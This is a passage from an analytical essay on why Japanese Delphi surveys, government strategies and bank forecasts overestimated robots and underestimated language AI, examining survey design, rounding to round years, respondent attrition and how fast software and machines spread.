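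Language technology had organised supporters in the 2010s, but governments gave them less than they gave robotics. In Europe, META-NET linked 60 research centres in 34 countries, and the trade association LT-Innovate represented companies. In 2013 META-NET published a research agenda that proposed automatic translation for all of Europe and "socially aware interactive assistants" by 2020, a fairly good description of what arrived a few years later. The Commission funded the network and many separate projects, but it never gave the field a partnership like SPARC.

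In April 2014, Japan's communications ministry announced a plan to have speech translation ready for foreign visitors by the 2020 Olympics. The ministry, a state laboratory and interested companies backed this language forecast with a date, just as other groups did for robots. The laboratory's translation app was working long before the deadline, and from 2017 travellers could buy a pocket translator. The translations were often clumsy, but the ministry and its partners had set a target that engineers could meet.

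The robot strategy treated language as a component of robots. The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization expected better voice recognition to make robots easier to operate, and listed natural conversation and translation among the unsolved problems in robots' artificial intelligence. The strategy described what robots might do for hotels, farms and hospitals, but not what software without a robot might do for an office.

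The largest sums for language research came from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which paid for it out of their own revenue and did not need to persuade a finance ministry to fund it. They did promote the technology, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2016 that "bots are the new apps". But they had little reason to publish a national market forecast for 2025, which may be why official foresight reports devote so many more pages to robots than to language software. This imbalance affects which futures people discuss, but it does not by itself make forecasters date advances in language AI too late.

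### The new projections for humanoids

Investment banks now publish the boldest robot forecasts. In 2024 Goldman Sachs projected that the world market for humanoid robots would reach $38 billion in 2035, with 1.4 million sold that year. A little over a year earlier, its forecast had been $6 billion. In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050 and yearly revenue of about $5 trillion, including parts, repairs and support.

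These projections have much the same structure as the older ones. The analyst starts from a need, usually the number of workers or the wages they earn, and multiplies it by three guesses:

sales = workers × share whose work suits a humanoid × share of employers who buy × price.

If each of the three guesses is twice the true value, the forecast is eight times too high. Officials in 2015 used a similar method when they based their estimate of the care market on demand at nursing sites. The forecast horizon has also changed little. The Japan Robot Association looked 24 years ahead in 2001, and Morgan Stanley later looked 25 years ahead.

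Some differences between the two periods favour the banks' forecasts. Humanoids are already on sale and their prices are falling, whereas useful home robots barely existed in 2001. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of the humanoids in its forecast to work in industry and commerce, and only about 80 million to be in homes, so it does not rely on the home market, which failed to appear last time. It also expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s. Still, going from roughly 20,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050 would take growth of about 54% a year for 25 years. By comparison, the number of industrial robots at work grew by about 11% a year between 2019 and 2025.

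The interested parties have also changed and now include banks, which earn fees when clients trade shares or when a robot maker sells its own. Governments are still involved, but they do not always encourage the excitement. In November 2025, China's economic planning agency, which supports the industry, warned of a bubble because more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids and many of the machines were nearly identical.

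## How the surveys and models were built

Experts with good judgement and nothing to sell can still produce misleading forecasts if the questionnaire divides up future developments badly or the organisers process the answers badly. The design of Japan's surveys may itself have caused errors.

### One question for each application

NISTEP's experts gave each application its own date, and McKinsey's did the same for each capability. A simple calculation shows what this leaves out.

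Suppose a questionnaire lists eight language tasks, and an expert thinks each has a 10% chance of getting its own specialised program by 2022. If the eight inventions are independent, the chance of getting all eight by then is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. If there is also a 20% chance that somebody builds a general system that can do all eight, the chance for each task rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and the chance for all eight together is at least 20%. An expert who considers the tasks one by one can easily forget the general system, because no question mentions it. Even if the expert remembers it, the questionnaire has no place to record that the eight dates depend on one another.

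Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), of NISTEP, searched the topics of past surveys for the term "AI" or its Japanese equivalent. The term appeared in no topics in the 2010 survey, 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth survey, whose results came out in 2025. The six from 2015 included AI as a language teacher, a participant in conversations and a sports referee. Only the twelfth survey has a topic about a general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, and NISTEP sent it out 19 months after the release of ChatGPT.

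The Delphi method lets panels include general systems. The surveys of 1987 and 1992 had a topic on AI that imitates the brain's thought process. The 2015 list also included a general learner, but it was a robot that grows from an infant's abilities to an adult's working skills.

Asking separate questions probably did little to distort the individual dates, since the dates experts predicted for demonstrations of language software were about right on average. But it would have led anyone who read the survey in 2015 to expect many separate language products from many laboratories, and given them no reason to prepare for one program that did most of those products' jobs.

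### Starting from a need

Japan's panels increasingly chose topics by asking what society would need. For the 1997 survey, according to Cuhls, the organisers asked the technology committees to consider an ageing society, safety and the environment. In 2001 they added three committees of cultural and social scientists to identify future needs, and one dealt only with ageing. The 2015 exercise began with social changes, some of which the staff found in a database of magazine articles. Workshop participants discussed how to respond, and the technology committees drew on those responses in writing their topics, as NISTEP's *Scenario Planning from the Viewpoint of Globalization* (2015) explains.

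Forecasters who start from a need tend to arrive at a device that does the work of the missing people. If a country will be short of carers, the obvious request is a machine that lifts and washes people. The shortage is easy to forecast, because everyone who will be 80 in 2035 was already alive in 2015. But a reliable forecast of the need doesn't show whether engineers can build the machine. The need for a machine and the ability to build it are easy to confuse when a report puts them in the same sentence.

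The scores Kishimoto and Tomizawa collected show how much weight experts gave to labour shortages. Of the 29 AI topics in the 2019 survey, experts rated a robot to relieve the shortage of farm workers most important, with 89 points. They gave 73 to software that does a secretary's work and 72 to software that drafts legal documents. The scores measure how important the experts thought each topic was, not how soon they expected it.

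A later NISTEP study, *Comparative Analysis of Backcast and Forecast in S&T Foresight 2019* (Yokoo and Kurogi, 2020), compared this approach of working back from needs with working forward from existing research. Starting from needs rarely identified basic technologies whose use is hard to picture. In 2014, a network that predicts the next word was such a technology, and nobody starting from a shortage of nurses or farm workers would have asked for one.

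Still, people also need interpreters and doctors' notes, and the 2015 survey covered both. So starting from people's needs explains the choice of topics better than it explains why the forecast dates were wrong. This approach harmed market projections more directly.

### What Japan was good at

The 2015 exercise ended with scenarios for 2030, one of which described how Japan could lead the world. It was based on the experts' opinion that Japan was strong in hardware but weak in software, especially in using very large amounts of data, and lacked specialists. In the scenario, Japan uses its strength in devices to collect and analyse data about people's lives, and builds new industries on the results.

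The scenarios for particular themes have the same emphasis. In the manufacturing scenario, robots take on awkward work in factories and more households own a robot. The scenario for services and information technology, where language software might have appeared, is mostly about transport and includes a cloud service that matches passengers to buses and taxis. One reason, according to NISTEP, is that the idea makes use of the car industry, where Japan has an advantage.

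The experts were right about Japan's strengths in 2015, but skill at making robot arms is poor evidence that robots will soon be useful in homes, and a shortage of Japanese programmers does not slow a company in San Francisco. A plan for national leadership naturally focuses on what the nation does well, so readers who treat it as a global forecast will expect too much from those fields.

This can't have affected the survey's dates much. The experts had answered the questionnaire before NISTEP wrote the scenarios, and technological realisation could happen anywhere in the world. NISTEP also described the scenarios as lying between a desirable future and an extension of the present, so they are not predictions.

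### Round years

People who forecast a decade ahead tend to choose years ending in 0 or 5. Yokoo and Koshiba counted the dates of 931 topics in the 2015 survey. For technological realisation, 245 topics have a median of exactly 2020 and 362 of 2025, while 253 fall in the four years between. For social implementation, 401 have a median of exactly 2025, and another 237 fall between 2030 and 2034, probably most of them in 2030.

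The individual answers cluster just as heavily on a few years. Among people who took part in both rounds, more than 60% of the first-round dates for realisation were 2020, 2025 or 2030. About 2,300 answers were for 2030, compared with about 400 for the previous four years combined.

A date of 2025 therefore often meant "in about ten years". An expert who expected 2023 and one who expected 2027 could both have written 2025, so we can learn almost nothing about their judgement from an error of two years. Rounding also helps to explain why natural conversation and independent living for old people got the same realisation date, although respondents were much more confident about the second. But rounding makes some dates earlier and others later, so it can't explain why one kind of technology arrived later than forecast and another earlier.

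A similar habit did push language forecasts in one direction. Respondents who gave both dates for a topic most often put them five years apart, and some who had chosen other gaps switched to five years in the second round. The published gap for natural conversation was also five years. On the generous reading, the product date was eight years too late, and this gap accounts for five of those years.

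### What the second round changed

NISTEP published mainly first-round dates, and the second round moved about a fifth of them later. It also brought the answers closer together for about half of the topics, and the typical range shrank to about five years. (This is sometimes misread as a range that shrank by five years.)

Agreement of this kind does not always mean that people have better information. When people revised a realisation date, they moved towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. A few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, some respondents to an earlier Japanese survey wrote that such a breakthrough might come soon, but the averaged results left out their comments.

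Only 45% of the first-round respondents answered the second round, so differences between the rounds did not reflect only changes of mind. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore compared the two rounds for those people alone. The median date for realisation then moved later for 16% of topics and earlier for 8%, compared with 22% and 6% when they included everyone. Some of the apparent caution therefore came from who stayed in the survey, because those people had often given later dates than the others in the first round.

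NISTEP had seen the same move towards later dates in surveys before 2014. If it had published the 2014 survey's second-round dates, some robot forecasts would probably have looked less optimistic, but some forecasts for language products, which were already too late, would have been even later. Leaving out the second round can therefore explain a little of the optimism about robots but none of the caution about language.

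### Reaching a million users

Forecasters also had to estimate how long a working technology would take to spread, which differs greatly between software and machines. If a language app started with 1,000 users and the number doubled every week, it would have just over a million after ten weeks (1,000 × 2¹⁰).

Now suppose a company delivers 1,000 care robots in its first year and increases its output by 40% every year, which is very fast for a manufacturer. After n years it has delivered

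1,000 × (1.4ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.4

robots in total, and it passes a million in the eighteenth year. Even if it doubled its output every year, it would need ten years.

After delivery, robots also have to be installed and maintained. If two technicians take a day to install each robot and train the staff, a million robots need two million working days, or about 9,000 technicians working for a year. If each robot then needs half a day of maintenance a year, the company needs about 2,300 full-time technicians for as long as the robots are in use. Language models run on expensive chips, but customers already own the phone or computer they need to use them. When one customer logs off, the same chip can serve another anywhere in the country, while a lifting robot can only help people where it is installed.

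The real figures differ by even more. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while factories took about half a century to put a million robots to work. Machines can spread faster if they are cheap and need no installation. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, which buyers just put on the floor, came out in 2002 and passed a million sales about two years later.

Service robots have taken longer than language technology to move from the laboratory into use in society, but respondents to the 2015 survey expected the opposite. On average, they allowed five years for speech and language topics and only four for service robots. McKinsey based its adoption curves on earlier technologies, which had spread much more slowly than ChatGPT later did.

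Of these design problems, the neglect of copying best explains why language products arrived earlier than forecast, but it explains much less about how quickly they replace workers such as language teachers.

### How the older surveys scored

Since the 1992 survey, NISTEP has asked expert panels to check what became of the topics in earlier surveys. According to Cuhls, the panels judged that 69% of the topics from 1971, 68% from 1977, 73% from 1982 and 66% from 1987 had come true at least partly. The panels ignored the dates, so a technology that the experts expected to arrive in 1985 and that arrived in 2005 counts as a success. The rates are therefore mostly evidence that the committees chose topics that were possible.

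Yokoo reports that a high share of the information technology topics had come fully true. Health, life sciences and the environment did well if partial successes count, while transport and energy did badly.

Panels also recorded why topics failed. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures in medicine and health. In energy, transport, construction and space, cost was often a problem too. In electronics and communications, another technology often met the same need first. For example, the 1992 experts expected cars to navigate with a fibre-optic gyrocompass by 2004, and the 1987 experts expected people to read digital books from optical memory cards by 1997. Car navigation and digital books both arrived, but they used other technologies.

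Some topics stayed about the same number of years away for decades. The best example is a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. Where the table lists two years for one survey, two panels had included the topic.

| Survey | Forecast for practical or effective treatment | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
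| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |

The 2010 survey forecast that a drug for this purpose would come into general clinical use in 2032, another 22 years away. Forecasts of household robots by Moravec and the robot association have a similar history.

Other forecasts were too late. The 1992 experts expected 46 life-science topics to come true after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the panel judged that 29 already had, at least partly. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true early. The same questionnaire and averaging therefore produced errors in opposite directions, depending on the field. This is good evidence that the Delphi method alone does not explain the contrast between robots and language software.

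### The surveys of 2019 and 2024

NISTEP changed its method after the 2015 survey. It reports that its 2019 survey covered 702 topics and that 5,352 of the 6,697 people who answered the first round also answered the second. That is 80%, compared with 45% in 2014. According to slides from MEXT, Japan's education and science ministry, NISTEP looked widely for respondents, including through some 80 learned societies and a national database of researchers. NISTEP also merged information technology and services into one field, which put most topics about software and service robots on the same list.

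Respondents could no longer name an exact year. They instead chose a five-year band, such as 2026 to 2030, or an open first band for anything earlier. The twelfth survey, in 2024, used later bands, starting with "2030 or earlier", according to NISTEP. Bands avoid the false precision of a date like 2025, but they make fast-moving technologies harder to date. In the 2024 survey, an expert who expects a language tool in 2025 and one who expects a kitchen robot in 2030 would both choose "2030 or earlier".

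The bands can also make near dates look later than the experts meant. Suppose 60 of 100 experts expect a program in 2025 and the other 40 expect it after 2030. The median answer is 2025, but the organisers see only 60 ticks in the first band. If they spread those ticks evenly from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2030, the fiftieth tick, which marks the median, falls in late 2029, more than four years after most of the experts expected the program.

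Comparing dates between surveys has therefore become risky. A topic's forecast date can move by several years because of the bands or because more people answered the second round, even if nobody has changed their mind. The cleanest comparison is the 2021 follow-up to the 2019 survey, in which NISTEP asked about the same topics again after the start of the pandemic. Forecast dates that had been early moved earlier and those that had been late moved later, regardless of whether the topic involved a machine or a program.

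The twelfth survey fills the largest gap in the 2015 list. Besides the general-purpose AI, it covers personal AI assistants, AI that forms and tests hypotheses, and how society should respond if machines surpass people. Experts gave the general-purpose AI 79 points for importance, fewer than the 86 they gave to using AI to create jobs and halve working hours. Neither ranked near the top of the survey. The five topics rated most important, according to the science journalist Koiwai (2026), concerned battery recycling, urban floods, failing river embankments, cyberattacks and weather forecasts.
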